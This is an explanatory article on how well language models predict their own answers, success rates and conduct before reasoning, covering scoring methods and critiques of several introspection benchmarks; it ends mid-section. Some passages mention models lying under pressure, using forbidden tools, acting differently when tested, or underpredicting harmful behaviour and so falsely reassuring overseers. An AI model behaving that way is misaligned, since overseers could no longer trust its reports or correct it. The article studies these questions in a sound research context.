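# How accurately language models predict their own answers before reasoning

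## What it means for a model to predict its own answer, and how the prediction is scored

A large language model is a computer program that writes text one token at a time. A token is usually a word or part of a word. For any text so far, the model computes a probability for every token that could come next. The software running the model then draws one at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the process. *Me, Myself, and π* (Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) describes the model as a stochastic policy $\pi(a \mid s)$, where the state $s$ is the text so far and the action $a$ is the next word. Because the draw is random, the same question can get different answers. A setting called the temperature controls how random the draw is. At temperature 0, the software always takes the most probable token, and repeated runs come out nearly identical.

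Many current models write a reasoning trace before they answer a hard question. The trace is text that works through the problem, and it is sometimes thousands of tokens long. The final answer follows, and it may be a number, a choice among options or, for a model that operates software tools, an action such as sending an email. Every token of the final answer depends on the whole trace, including any early mistakes. A direct answer is the one the same model gives when it has to reply without a trace.

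A self-prediction is a statement a model makes, before reasoning, about its own later answer, success or conduct. A user can ask for one by asking the model what it will conclude, whether it will get the problem right, or what it will do. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) did the early work on models that judge their own knowledge in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, and researchers have since developed more methods.

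### Three things to predict

In the simplest kind of self-prediction, a model predicts which answer it will give. In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) take an ordinary prompt, such as a request to complete a sentence that begins "Early in 1931, the", and ask the model what the second character of its output would be if it received that prompt. In a separate session, they give it the prompt itself. If it writes "Kingdom of Nejd", the correct prediction was "i". They ask for a property of the output because a model could respond to "what would you write?" by just continuing the sentence, which takes no self-knowledge. Other properties they test include whether a number will be odd or even and whether a choice will favour wealth.

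A model can also state whether it will be right, usually as a probability. Some experimenters have the model write a number. Fu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Feeling of Knowing in Large Language Models*, ask a yes-or-no question instead, whether the model can answer correctly, and take the probabilities that the model assigns to the two words:

$$J = \frac{P(\text{yes})}{P(\text{yes}) + P(\text{no})}$$

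If the model puts 0.6 on "yes", 0.2 on "no" and the rest on other words, $J$ is 0.75.

It is easy to assume that a model able to foresee its answer could also foresee its success. The two come apart whenever a model is reliably wrong. Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition when trained to predict their own accuracy*, measure both on multiple-choice questions. Their accuracy score is the probability that the model gives to the correct option. Their output consistency score is how far the probabilities pile up on a single option, correct or not:

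$$\text{consistency} = 1 - \frac{H(p)}{\log M}, \qquad H(p) = -\sum_a p(a)\log p(a)$$

Here $M$ is the number of options and $H$ is the entropy, a measure of how spread out the probabilities are. Consistency is 0 when all options are equally likely and 1 when one option has all the probability. If a model answering a four-option question puts 97% on a wrong option and 1% on each of the others, its consistency is 0.88 and its accuracy is 0.01. Its answer is easy to predict, but anyone who predicted that it would answer correctly would nearly always be wrong.

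Predicting success also requires a view of what the correct answer is, which predicting an answer does not. Blandfort and Pawar (2026) point out in *Strangers to Themselves* that a test scored against an answer key mixes a model's knowledge of its own response with its knowledge of the ground truth. Even full access to its own workings would not give a model the second kind of knowledge.

Predictions of conduct are about what a model does when correctness is not the main issue, such as whether it gives in when a user insists on a wrong answer, uses a forbidden tool, or lies under pressure. A single run is little evidence of how a model tends to behave, so researchers usually work with rates. Blandfort and Pawar use "condition" for one cell of an evaluation, such as one exam subject in a test of giving in. The condition's rate is how often the model showed the behavior in that cell. The model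 predicts this rate, for example by estimating the share of chemistry questions on which it will drop a correct answer after the user pushes back.

### Why the prediction comes without reasoning

Binder and colleagues do not let the model write a reasoning trace while it predicts, and Naphade and colleagues instruct it to answer immediately, without thinking or explaining. An experiment on self-knowledge would mean little without this restriction. Suppose a model must predict which of two actions it will choose after reasoning about an ethical dilemma. If it could reason before predicting, it could work through the dilemma and report the action it arrived at. That prediction would often be correct, but it would be a second run of the task, so its accuracy would measure only how similar the two runs are.

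A model that is not allowed to write out its reasoning still does a good deal of computation between reading a question and producing the first token of its reply. Binder and colleagues suggest, without testing the mechanism, that some of this computation could be a silent simulation, in which the model internally computes its output for the hypothetical prompt and then the property in question. Such a simulation seems quite feasible when the property is the second character of a short phrase. It is much less plausible when the answer normally takes pages of reasoning, because the model has to make its prediction before writing any of those pages. An accurate prediction there would have to come from some shortcut.

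A prediction made before the first token of reasoning and one made fifty tokens in are different measurements, and a study that mixes them will be hard to interpret. Fu and colleagues had Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, write solutions to mathematics problems, then asked it at successive points in each solution whether it could solve the problem correctly. $J$ moved from the middle towards 0 or 1 as the solution progressed. The researchers compared this shift with the model's eventual yes or no, but did not check in that experiment whether the growing certainty was justified.

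In ordinary use, someone who only wants the best available forecast is better off letting the model reason, or running the task and looking at the result.

### What such predictions are for

If running the task is the better forecast, a prediction is useful only when running the task is expensive, risky or impossible to arrange. Developers test a model's behaviour by placing it in constructed situations, but Blandfort and Pawar note that such tests cover only a small fraction of the settings a deployed model may encounter. Coverage is thinnest for long tasks that involve tools and several parties, which are expensive to build and hard to measure faithfully. Asking a model what it would do takes a few seconds. If its replies were accurate, they could provide information about situations for which nobody has built a test.

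Fu and colleagues list three practical decisions that depend on predictions of success: whether a system should answer or abstain, whether it should look something up first, and whether it should pass the question to a different model. Making these decisions before the system starts on an answer saves the most work. Overconfidence lets wrong answers through, while underconfidence makes a system refuse questions it would have got right.

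At least one developer, Anthropic, explicitly aims for accurate self-prediction. It trains its Claude models using a document that describes the values and conduct it wants from them. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith et al., 2026) asks Claude to try "to accurately predict your own behaviors when asked to do so". The request is in a list of "broadly safe" behaviours, under honesty and transparency towards the people and organisations responsible for the model. Nearby is a request that Claude behave the same way whether or not it thinks someone is testing it. An overseer who asks a model about a coming task can rely on the reply only if it is accurate. The request describes a training aim and isn't evidence that Claude can predict its own behaviour, and the document warns that Claude's behaviour might not always match its ideals.

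### The answer distribution and the noise ceiling

Scoring a prediction requires knowing what the model actually answers, and because of the random draw, the answer often varies between runs. The answer distribution is how often each final answer appears when the same model gets the same question many times. Suppose a model answers A in 7 of 10 runs and B in the other 3. If those shares hold in the long run, the best guess about any further run is A, and it will be right 70% of the time. No predictor can beat that on average, even with complete knowledge of the model's inner workings, because the remaining uncertainty comes from the draw itself. The best score a perfect predictor can achieve is called the noise ceiling.

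How good a score is depends on the ceiling. An accuracy of 65% would be close to the best possible on the question above, but poor on a question where the model always answers A. A model that predicted itself by drawing an answer from its own distribution would fall short of the ceiling. On the question above, it would predict A in 70% of cases and B in 30%, and so match a fresh run with probability $0.7 \times 0.7 + 0.3 \times 0.3 = 0.58$. Re-running the model is therefore a slightly worse way to predict its next answer than naming its most common answer, which would match with probability 0.7.

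Ten runs also give only a rough estimate of the ceiling, since a result of 7 out of 10 is compatible with a long-run share anywhere from about 40% to 89%. There are two common ways around this problem. One is to run the model at temperature 0, as Binder and colleagues do for much of their test, so that it has in effect one answer per question and the ceiling rises to nearly 100%. The test then concerns one fixed output, though, while people mostly use models with some randomness. The other is to have the predictor give a whole distribution and to score that.

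The usual score for a whole distribution is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence. With $p(a)$ for the actual share of answer $a$ and $q(a)$ for the predicted share, it is

$$KL(p \parallel q) = \sum_a p(a)\,\log\frac{p(a)}{q(a)}$$

A perfect prediction has a divergence of 0, and larger values are worse. For the model that answers A 70% of the time, a prediction of 50–50 gives a divergence of 0.08 (with natural logarithms), and 90–10 gives 0.15. A prediction of 99–1 gives 0.78, even though it correctly makes A the more likely answer. The measure heavily penalises a prediction that gives very low probability to an answer that does appear, and the divergence is infinite if that probability is zero. An estimate based on counts from only ten runs can contain such a zero by chance, so anyone working from counts has to smooth them first.

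### Scoring probabilities of success

For predictions of success, let $p_i$ be the model's stated probability of success on attempt $i$, and let $c_i$ be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Two properties matter, and a model can have either one without the other.

Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies: of all the attempts to which the model gives 70%, about 70% should succeed. The standard summary is the expected calibration error, or ECE. The experimenter sorts the $n$ predictions into $M$ bins $B_1, \ldots, B_M$ by stated probability, takes the gap in each bin between average confidence and actual success rate, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its size:

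$$ECE = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\,acc(B_m) - conf(B_m)\,\bigr|$$

Discrimination is how well the predictions separate attempts that succeed from attempts that fail. Its standard summary has the unlovely name of area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, or AUROC. In words it is simpler. Pick one successful attempt and one failed attempt at random; the AUROC is the probability that the successful one had the higher prediction, with ties counting half:

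$$AUROC = P(p_i > p_j) + \tfrac{1}{2}P(p_i = p_j), \qquad c_i = 1,\ c_j = 0$$

AUROC is 0.5 for chance predictions and 1 for perfect separation. It depends only on the ranking of the predictions, so halving every probability would not change it.

The Brier score is sensitive to both properties. It is the average squared distance between the stated probability and the outcome, and lower is better:

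$$Brier = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(p_i - c_i)^2$$

A single number is not enough to score these predictions, as a small example shows. Suppose a model solves four tasks at rates of 0.8, 0.8, 0.2 and 0.2 over many runs, and we have three sets of predictions for those tasks.

| Predictions for the four tasks | ECE | Brier score | AUROC | Correlation with the true rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.50 | undefined |
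| 0.8, 0.8, 0.2, 0.2 | 0 | 0.16 | 0.80 | 1 |
| 1.0, 1.0, 0.6, 0.6 | 0.30 | 0.26 | 0.80 | 1 |

The model that predicts 0.5 for every task has a calibration error of zero, because all its predictions fall into one bin and the average success rate in that bin is also 0.5. But nobody could use these predictions to decide which task to hand to someone else. Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026) warn in *CALIBER* that a model that predicts its average accuracy for every question can look well calibrated even though its predictions carry no information about which answers are likely to be wrong.

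The predictions in the bottom row have the opposite fault. They rank the tasks correctly, so the AUROC is as high as possible, but they are far too optimistic. Their Brier score is even slightly worse than that of an uninformative prediction of 0.5 for every task. They are still excellent for someone who only needs to rank tasks, but they would badly mislead someone deciding whether a predicted 60% chance is good enough, because the true chance is 20%.

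The middle row gives the true rates, and its scores are still not perfect, which is the noise ceiling again. A task with a success rate of 0.8 fails one time in five, and no advance estimate can tell which time. For a task with true success rate $q$ and stated probability $p$, the expected Brier score splits into two parts:

$$E\bigl[(p-c)^2\bigr] = (p-q)^2 + q(1-q)$$

Better prediction can shrink $(p-q)^2$ to zero. The other term, $q(1-q)$, comes from the randomness of the runs, so the predictor can't reduce it. Here it is 0.16, so the best possible Brier score on these tasks is 0.16 and the best possible AUROC is 0.80. Published scores are hard to compare across sets of questions because a benchmark full of problems that a model either always or never solves allows much better scores than a benchmark of borderline ones.

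### Scoring predictions of conduct

Where both the prediction and the behaviour are rates, the natural measure is correlation across conditions. With $\hat y_i$ for the predicted rate in condition $i$, $y_i$ for the measured rate, and bars for averages, the Pearson correlation is

$$r = \frac{\sum_i (\hat y_i - \bar{\hat y})(y_i - \bar y)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (\hat y_i - \bar{\hat y})^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i (y_i - \bar y)^2}}$$

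The correlation runs from −1 to 1 and is high when the model predicts higher rates of the behaviour in the conditions where it occurs more often. If a model predicts the same rate everywhere, for example that it would never give in to a user, the correlation is undefined because the predictions do not vary. Blandfort and Pawar score this case as zero.

Correlation does not depend on the overall level of the predictions. Suppose a model gives in to pushback in 40%, 50% and 60% of cases across three subjects, but predicts 5%, 10% and 15%. The correlation is a perfect 1, even though every prediction is between 35 and 45 percentage points too low. To catch this, Blandfort and Pawar also report the mean absolute error, the average size of the errors, and the signed bias, the average error with its sign kept. In this example they are 40 and −40 percentage points. The bias matters most for harmful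 conduct, where a model that ranks dangerous situations correctly but predicts near-zero rates for all of them could falsely reassure people.

Rates have a noise ceiling too. If a model's true rate in some condition is 50% and the experimenter measures it on 20 questions, the standard error is about 11 percentage points, so even a perfect prediction would typically miss the measured rate by about that much. Blandfort and Pawar estimate this ceiling by simulating pairs of repeat measurements from the recorded rates and sample sizes, correlating the two measurements in each pair, and taking the square root of that correlation. They take the square root because both repeat measurements are noisy, whereas a perfect prediction would be compared with only one noisy measurement. They discard cases where the ceiling falls below about 0.71, because measurement error then outweighs the signal. Without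 a step like this, a low correlation could mean either that the model cannot predict itself or that there was no stable pattern to predict.

### Confidence before and after reasoning

Stated probabilities of success come in two versions that are easy to confuse. Pre-confidence is the probability, stated before reasoning, that the model will solve the problem. Post-confidence is the probability, stated after the trace and the answer, that the answer it gave is right. *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) borrows names from the psychology of memory for the pair, "feeling of knowing" and "judgement of learning". Finlay and colleagues write them as probabilities given different information. With $x$ for the question, $z$ for the reasoning trace and $\hat y$ for the answer,

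$$p_{\text{pre}} = P(c = 1 \mid x), \qquad p_{\text{post}} = P(c = 1 \mid x, z, \hat y)$$

Pre-confidence is therefore an estimate of how often the model would answer the question correctly across all possible runs, while post-confidence is an estimate of whether its answer in one particular run is correct. If a model solves a problem in 70% of runs, its ideal pre-confidence is 0.7. If it then makes an algebra slip and gets a wrong answer, a post-confidence of 0.1 would be a good estimate, but the earlier 0.7 was still correct. If the model could recognise every slip, its post-confidence would be 1 in 70% of runs and 0 in the other 30%, which averages to 0.7. In general, ideal post-confidence averages over many runs to ideal pre-confidence.

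This makes a direct comparison of pre-confidence and post-confidence slightly unfair. *Beyond Calibration* (2026) reports the calibration error, Brier score and AUROC for both side by side, which is useful to anyone deciding when to ask a model for its confidence. But on the problem just described, the best possible Brier score is $0.7 \times 0.3 = 0.21$ for pre-confidence and 0 for post-confidence. Part of any gap between them therefore reflects the information available at the time, not how well the model judges itself.

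### What a self-prediction has to beat

A model can predict its own answers accurately for ordinary reasons that don't involve self-knowledge. To rule these out, we need to compare its score with the score a predictor without self-knowledge would get on the same questions.

The simplest baseline for self-prediction is to always guess the model's most common answer. Binder and colleagues give the example of a model that continues number sequences and produces an even number 80% of the time. Guessing "even" on every question, without looking at the sequence, would score 80%. They count self-prediction as a failure unless its accuracy exceeds that baseline. Interpreting an accuracy score therefore requires knowing how often the model gives its most common answer.

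For models that reason, the direct answer, given without reasoning, is a harder baseline to beat. If reasoning seldom changes a model's answer, the direct answer is already a good forecast of the final one, and a self-prediction might simply repeat it. To check, Naphade and colleagues collect three distributions for each of their ethical dilemmas: $p$, the model's choices after reasoning; $p'$, its predictions of those choices; and $p^*$, its direct answers. They then test whether $KL(p \parallel p')$ is smaller than $KL(p \parallel p^*)$, which would mean that the predictions are closer than the direct answers to the model's choices after reasoning.

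This test is sensible, but a prediction can score better than the direct answer just by being less confident, because KL divergence heavily penalizes overconfidence. Suppose the final answers split 70–30, as in the earlier case, and the direct answers split 99–1. The direct answers score 0.78, while a 50–50 prediction scores 0.08, which is much better even though it contains no information about the dilemma. Asking a model to predict its own answer may simply make it hedge, so a better score could reflect either hedging or foresight. Checking whether the predictions also identify the option that the final answers favour more often than the direct answers do would help to separate the two.

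In cross-prediction, a second model predicts the target model's behaviour. This comparison is useful because some questions are hard for every model, so the target could predict its own failures on them without knowing its own particular strengths. Kadavath and colleagues noted that a model might be learning how hard a question is in general rather than whether it knows the answer. *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition* (2026) found that a model's estimate of difficulty was about as informative about another model's performance as about its own. Binder and colleagues train both models on the same examples of the target's behaviour, so that a lack of data can't explain a worse prediction by the second model. If the target still predicts itself better, it seems to have privileged access, meaning information about itself that an outside observer with the same behavioural data lacks.

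The outsider can also be a simple classifier. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, hold that a report shows privileged access only if it depends on internal states beyond what the input alone provides, and they test this with classifiers given only the input. If such a classifier predicts the model's answers as well as the model does, the wording of the question was enough to make the prediction, and the test cannot show that the model used anything else. All of these comparisons depend on the quality of the outsider, because beating a weak one is little evidence of privileged access.

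Predictions about conduct can also be tested with a generic-subject question. Blandfort and Pawar ask a model how often it would abandon a correct answer under pressure, then ask the same question about capable AI agents in general. Models are trained on a great deal of text about AI assistants, so what they say about themselves may describe assistants in general. If the generic version predicts a model's behaviour as well as the personal version does, asking the model about itself has not improved the prediction. Blandfort and Pawar also predict a model's behaviour from the average of the rates measured in other models, without asking the model anything. A self-prediction can be less accurate than both alternatives and still be fairly accurate, because assistants resemble one another in many ways. It would then be a forecast about assistants in general, of little help in finding the situations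 where this model behaves differently.

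## Asking a model which answer it will reach

The most direct test is to have a model predict its answer, let it reason, and compare the two. Naphade and colleagues built the most elaborate version of this test for *Me, Myself, and π*, a benchmark called Introspect-Bench with 796 items in four tasks. In one task, the model predicts what it will conclude about an ethical dilemma after reasoning. In another, it predicts the k-th word of a reply it has yet to write. The other two tasks go from output to input. In one, a model identifies which of several paraphrased prompts produced a text it wrote. In the other, it writes ten clues to a secret word for a fresh copy of itself to guess. Every model scored above 90% on this guessing task, so it hardly separates them. The first two tasks matter most here because only they ask the model to predict an answer it has yet to give.

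### The ethical dilemmas

Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote 750 dilemmas, each a choice between an action A and an action B. Every dilemma combines a moral conflict, such as loyalty against truth, with a relationship, a setting and a complication. Three judge models gave their own probabilities for A and B, and the researchers kept the 196 dilemmas on which the judges disagreed strongly. The model under test then sees each dilemma with three different prompts:

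- For the reasoned distribution $p$, the prompt tells the model to think step by step, explain itself, and then write down its probabilities of taking A and B. The researchers average ten such runs.
- For the prediction $p'$, the prompt announces that the model is about to solve the dilemma step by step, tells it not to solve it yet, and asks for the probabilities it will give after reasoning. The researchers again average ten runs.
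- For the direct answer $p^*$, the prompt asks for the probabilities at once.

$p$ is an average of numbers that the model writes, and none of these prompts records a choice. A model that writes 0.6 every time gets the same $p$ as one that writes 0.9 in six of ten runs and 0.15 in the other four. The test measures whether a model can predict the probability it will state, which may differ from how often it would take the action.

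For their main result, Naphade and colleagues ran OpenAI's GPT-5.2 at five levels of reasoning effort, from none to extra high. On average, the model's predictions were much closer to its reasoned answers than its direct answers were ($KL(p \parallel p')$ was much lower than $KL(p \parallel p^*)$). They conclude that this "definitively shows that models latently have access to long-term policy behavior".

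### Foresight or hedging

That conclusion is too strong, because a prediction can get a lower KL divergence than the direct answer just by being closer to 50–50. Suppose GPT-5.2's reasoned distribution on some dilemma is 0.6 for A and 0.4 for B. A direct answer of 0.95 for A and 0.05 for B has a divergence of about 0.56 (with natural logarithms), while an uninformed 50–50 prediction has about 0.02. Even a prediction of 0.45 for A has a divergence of only about 0.05, although it favours the wrong action and the direct answer favours the right one.

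The prediction prompt also makes hedging more likely. The model has to predict the outcome of deliberation that hasn't happened yet, so the natural reply is a number nearer the middle.

A shuffling control would distinguish foresight from hedging by scoring each prediction against the reasoned distribution of a different dilemma. Scores should get clearly worse if the predictions contain information about particular dilemmas, and change little if they only hedge. For example, suppose one dilemma has a reasoned distribution of 0.6 and 0.4 and another has 0.4 and 0.6. A prediction of 0.5 and 0.5 would score the same against either, while a prediction that matched its own dilemma would score worse against the other.

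| Predictions for the two dilemmas (probability of A) | KL, correctly matched | KL, swapped |
|---|---|---|
| Extreme direct answers: 0.95, 0.05 | 0.56 | 1.14 |
| Uninformed: 0.5, 0.5 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Perfect: 0.6, 0.4 | 0 | 0.08 |

The direct answers have the worst scores in the table, but swapping them between dilemmas roughly doubles the divergence. This means that, unlike the 50–50 predictions, they contain information about which dilemma leads to which action.

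It would also help to pull all the direct answers towards 0.5 by a fixed rule, until they are as cautious on average as the predictions. In this example, a rule that turns 0.95 into 0.6 and 0.05 into 0.4 makes the direct answers perfect without any foresight. If GPT-5.2's predictions still beat its softened direct answers, that would be good evidence that asking it to look ahead had added something. Naphade and colleagues report neither control, nor the score from always answering 50–50. Their result is consistent with real foresight, but also with a model that becomes more cautious when asked about the future.

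### Other evidence from the benchmark

The benchmark's table covers ten other models but not GPT-5.2. Scores on the dilemmas range from 54.1% for Hermes 4 405B to 70.3% for Llama 3.3 70B. The paper gives no formula for these percentages, so readers can't tell what a constant prediction of 50–50 would have scored.

The word task is easier to interpret. A model receives a creative-writing request and predicts the k-th word of the reply it would write at temperature 0. The prediction must match the actual word, ignoring case and punctuation. Models scored between 38.2% and 60.4%. In the paper's main text, k runs from 1 to 10, but in the appendix, which gives the exact prompts, k is only 1, 2 or 3. If the appendix is right, even the best model got about 40% of its predictions wrong while looking at most three words ahead, although the noise ceiling at temperature 0 is close to 100%. Predicting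 the first word requires hardly any looking ahead, since the model was about to produce it anyway. The paper gives no baseline for always guessing a common opening word such as "The", which is also the sample answer in the prompt.

These scores make it less plausible that models can predict their answers to dilemmas long before reaching them, but don't rule it out. A model might well have a stable leaning towards one action even if the wording of its answer isn't yet fixed.

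The cross-model comparison, in which models also predict one another, provides a better reply to the hedging objection. Any model can write 50–50, so a universal hedge can't fully explain why models would predict themselves better than others predict them. The researchers found that they did, on average across the tasks (p = 0.021). The size of the advantage is hard to establish because one row of the score table is labelled "Self Introspection" without explanation, and it is not the average of the ten models listed. If that row gives the average score of models predicting themselves, and the other rows give each model's average score when predicting others, then models predicted themselves about 6 points better than others did on the dilemmas and 2 points better on the words, but about 4 points worse on recognising prompts.

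A model can have an advantage like this without foresight. The other models had no training on the target's behaviour. If every model reported its own inclination, each model's reports would match its own reasoned answers best, because a model resembles itself more than any other model. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a similar objection from Song and colleagues, who found that models predict similar models better, and predict themselves no better than similarity would explain.

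Naphade and colleagues also looked for a mechanism in the open model Qwen3-32B. They used the logit lens, which shows which answer a model would favour if its computation stopped at a given layer. In their example, the prediction run and the direct run diverged at layer 60. They then examined how much attention the last token at that layer gives to itself and to each earlier token. The last token gave itself a weight of 0.059 in the direct run and 0.008 in the prediction run, where attention was more spread out. Copying the attention pattern of the prediction run into the direct run produced 23.9% of the shift between the two answers. The entropy of the attention was on average 0.53 higher in the prediction runs, a highly significant difference. They call this "attention diffusion" and conjecture that it leads the model to consider the dilemma more broadly, much as reasoning would.

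The copying experiment is causal evidence that attention at layer 60 helps to shift the answer. It does not show that the answer shifts towards the one the model will reach after reasoning, and the diffuse attention could equally reflect hedging. Some of the difference may also come from prompt length, since the prediction prompt is longer and attention usually spreads out more when there are more tokens.

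In a further experiment, the researchers trained the smaller Qwen3-8B on 500 questions. For each question, the first or second word of the reply was a label chosen at random from a list of 50. The model could then answer questions such as "What will my first word likely be?", which it had not been trained on. The researchers take this as a sign that introspection can emerge from ordinary training. But they restricted these answers to the 50 labels, and training may have made each question's label the most likely reply to any prompt containing that question, even one that didn't ask for a prediction. A simple check would have been to show the trained model one of the questions and ask it to name any word from the list.

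### Making a model act on its expected answer

Models can easily hedge stated predictions, so it is useful to test whether they can act on the answer they expect to give. *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* (Ackerman, 2025) does this with the Second Chance Game. A model first answers a set of questions. In a new session, it sees one of the questions again, with a possibly false claim that its earlier answer was wrong and a request for a different one. The prompt doesn't include the earlier answer, so to comply reliably, the model has to work out what it would have said and avoid it.

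Since any change of wording shifts some answers, Ackerman also ran a neutral version in which the earlier response "was lost in transmission" and the model should choose again. With $c$ for the share of answers that change, the score is

$$\text{normalised lift} = \frac{c_{\text{game}} - c_{\text{neutral}}}{1 - c_{\text{neutral}}}$$

A model that changes 10% of its answers under the neutral prompt and 40% in the game has a lift of 0.33. A model that anticipated perfectly would have a lift of 1. The questions were 447 hard science problems and 500 factual ones, in multiple-choice and short-answer form. Many recent models had a positive lift, but even the best changed its answers only about half as often as it should have.

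A model could also raise its lift without anticipating its answer. Ackerman considered three ways it could do this, including choosing at random and picking options it considered implausible. Choosing at random would reduce its accuracy to chance on the questions it had originally missed, but nearly all the models stayed above chance. Picking implausible options would lead it to avoid its original second choice, but most models switched to that option. In Ackerman's interim report, *Do frontier LLMs know what they know*, GPT-4.1 moved to its second choice in 57% of changes on the science questions and 71% on the factual ones, compared with the 33% expected from a random choice among the remaining options.

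Some models may add noise, which was the only alternative explanation not ruled out. In Grok 3, Qwen 3 and some Gemini models, the probabilities were more spread out in the game than in the original test. Most of these models showed no such increase in spread under the neutral prompt, which differs by only a few words. Ackerman suggests that they may be compensating for being unable to anticipate their answers by varying them more when the prompt demands a change. On both sets of multiple-choice questions, only OpenAI's GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and GPT-4o Mini had a raised change rate that none of the alternatives could explain.

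These three are the best behavioural evidence for untrained anticipation, but a more modest explanation seems possible. Being told that its answer was wrong may make a model somewhat less likely to choose whichever option currently looks best, so that it switches only when that option is narrowly ahead. Ackerman's finding that models change their answers more often when they were unsure at first fits this explanation, because a model that knew its earlier answer should find it easiest to avoid when it had been sure. The interim report gives the opposite relationship between uncertainty and changing answers, so the finding may not be robust. The list of alternatives also omits the possibility that the model avoids the answer most models would find obvious. Telling GPT-4.1 that another model's answer was wrong would test this.

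It may mean little that a model can name its own answer. Ackerman observed that in a separate game, where models could pass a question to a teammate, Grok 3 sometimes volunteered what it would have said, and on factual questions this often matched its original answer. Yet it could not use that answer to choose a different one in the Second Chance Game, where it failed to raise its change rate on the same short-answer questions.

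The game mostly tested answers given without reasoning. Two Gemini models played with reasoning switched on. Both changed their answers more often than under the neutral prompt, but neither favoured its original runner-up more than chance on either set of questions. The game therefore offers little evidence that a model can predict the answer it will reach after long reasoning.

### Predictions set against reasoned answers

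Zeng, Assis and Wang (2026) use a better control for hedging in *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling*. They ask models nine kinds of question about their own behaviour, such as whether a change to the prompt would change their answer, and subtract a dummy predictor's score from the model's. The dummy uses only the model's overall pattern of behaviour, for instance by always predicting its average rate, so a model gains nothing by hedging the same way on every question. Among 18 models, DeepSeek-V3.1 had the best average skill, at +0.147.

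That number is better than it looks, because a skill of 1 is impossible on most tasks. If the dummy scores 0.8, for example, even a perfect predictor has a skill of only 0.2. But the control is weakest for the task most relevant to this section, in which the model predicts its full output. The dummy scores zero there by definition, so any stock phrasing that the prediction shares with the output counts as skill.

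One of their examples does compare a prediction with answers given after reasoning. The correct answer to a simple arithmetic problem about two people's combined weight is 623 pounds. The researchers added a note that one person's "recorded weight" was a pound less than the problem implies. After reasoning, GPT-5.5 changed its answer to 622 in 9 of 10 runs, Gemini 3.1 Pro in all 10, and Claude Opus 4.7 in 3. In a separate query, all three models predicted that the note would not change their answer and explained that they would trust the arithmetic. That query let them write a short explanation before the verdict, which is slightly more help than a strict self-prediction permits. All three made the same sensible prediction, and Claude's was right because the note usually didn't change its answer.

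*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* describes a similar result from earlier work. Laine and colleagues asked models which of two equally applicable rules they would follow in a given scenario, and every model did only marginally better than chance. Neither rule was the correct one, so the models had little on which to base a prediction.

The dilemma task in Introspect-Bench is harder still, because the model has to state probabilities that match its own later ones. *SelfReflect* (Kirchhof, Füger and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models can summarise the range of answers they would give and how likely each one is. The models failed with and without reasoning, and fine-tuning did not help. They succeeded only when the researchers sampled several of their answers and put those into the prompt, which amounts to running the task first.

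How much a self-prediction can add also depends on how well the direct answer already predicts the reasoned one. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) compares direct and reasoned answers from a model that forecasts events, getting the direct answer by closing the model's reasoning section before it can write anything there. The direct answer matched the model's most common reasoned answer on 67% of the test questions. A self-prediction would have to be right on more than two-thirds of those questions to be more informative than the direct answer. Reasoning also tended to concentrate probability on the leading candidate, so a habit of hedging would have made predictions worse on these questions. The GPT-5.2 comparison would be fairer if repeated on questions of this kind.

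Forcing an immediate answer matters because a model may reason even when the prompt forbids it. Ariel, Hadad and colleagues (2026), in *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought*, told 29 open models to show no working, and the models answered at length a third of the time. For the most accurate of the study's 36 models, written reasoning appeared to add only 2.7 percentage points of accuracy over answers given when the model was told to show no working, but 16.0 over answers that the researchers began for the model and cut off after a few words. *Thinking Inertia* (2026) measures how often models that have an off switch for reasoning still write explicit inference before the answer when reasoning is switched off.

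Introspect-Bench relies on instructions to output only two lines to keep models from reasoning in writing. A model that reasoned before predicting its answer would be doing the task a second time, which would inflate its score, while reasoning in the direct answers would make the baseline harder to beat. Written reasoning can greatly change the results of such tests. *Selective Deficits in LLM Mental Self-Modeling* (2026) tests whether models can act on what they themselves and others know. Without reasoning, no model did notably better than chance on its self-modelling task, but several recent models reached human level with reasoning.

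### Why long outputs are harder to predict

Long outputs are hard to predict partly because of chance. An unusual token early in a solution can change the rest of it. If a run has a 2% chance of going permanently off course at each of 50 points in a solution, only $0.98^{50}$, or about 36%, of runs stay on course. This randomness lowers the noise ceiling, so it limits every predictor equally.

Temperature 0 removes most of the randomness, but a model can still do only a fixed amount of processing before its first token. A reasoning trace lets it write down an intermediate result and build on it, hundreds of times. If the answer depends on a chain of such results, it may not exist anywhere in the model when the model is asked to predict it. *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* (2026) finds signs of this with probes that try to read the coming answer from internal activity. In a task that requires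 counting digits one at a time, the precise answer became readable only after the model had counted the last digit. In Qwen3-32B, the best early reading was less accurate than the model's own direct answer.

Other properties of a long output don't depend on such a chain, and a model may have information about them from the start. Length is one example, since a request for a detailed essay leads to a longer reply than a request for a definition. In *Emergent Response Planning in LLMs*, Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025) asked models to estimate the length of their replies in tokens and compared the estimates with replies from separate runs. The estimates of models without instruction training had almost no correlation with the true lengths, even when the models were given worked examples, and most instruction-trained models did only slightly better. Probes reading the same models' activity before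 the first token predicted the lengths far more accurately. The models therefore had usable information about reply length that their estimates didn't reflect.

Binder and colleagues found that models trained to predict their own behavior could predict properties of short outputs but still struggled with long ones, such as stories.

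## Whether a model predicts itself better than an outsider can

A model can predict its own short outputs correctly without using any information specific to itself. Large models learn from much the same text and often give similar answers, so a good guess about models in general will often be right about any one of them. For example, if nearly every model would complete a sentence with "France", nearly every model could predict that any other would.

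Binder and colleagues say a model introspects on a fact if it reports the fact correctly and a stronger model does not, even when trained on the first model's training data. Reporting that the second digit of 9 × 4 is 6 doesn't qualify, because other models can work that out. GPT-4o correctly giving its own name doesn't qualify either, because the name probably comes from its training data or its prompt.

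### Two models trained on the same facts

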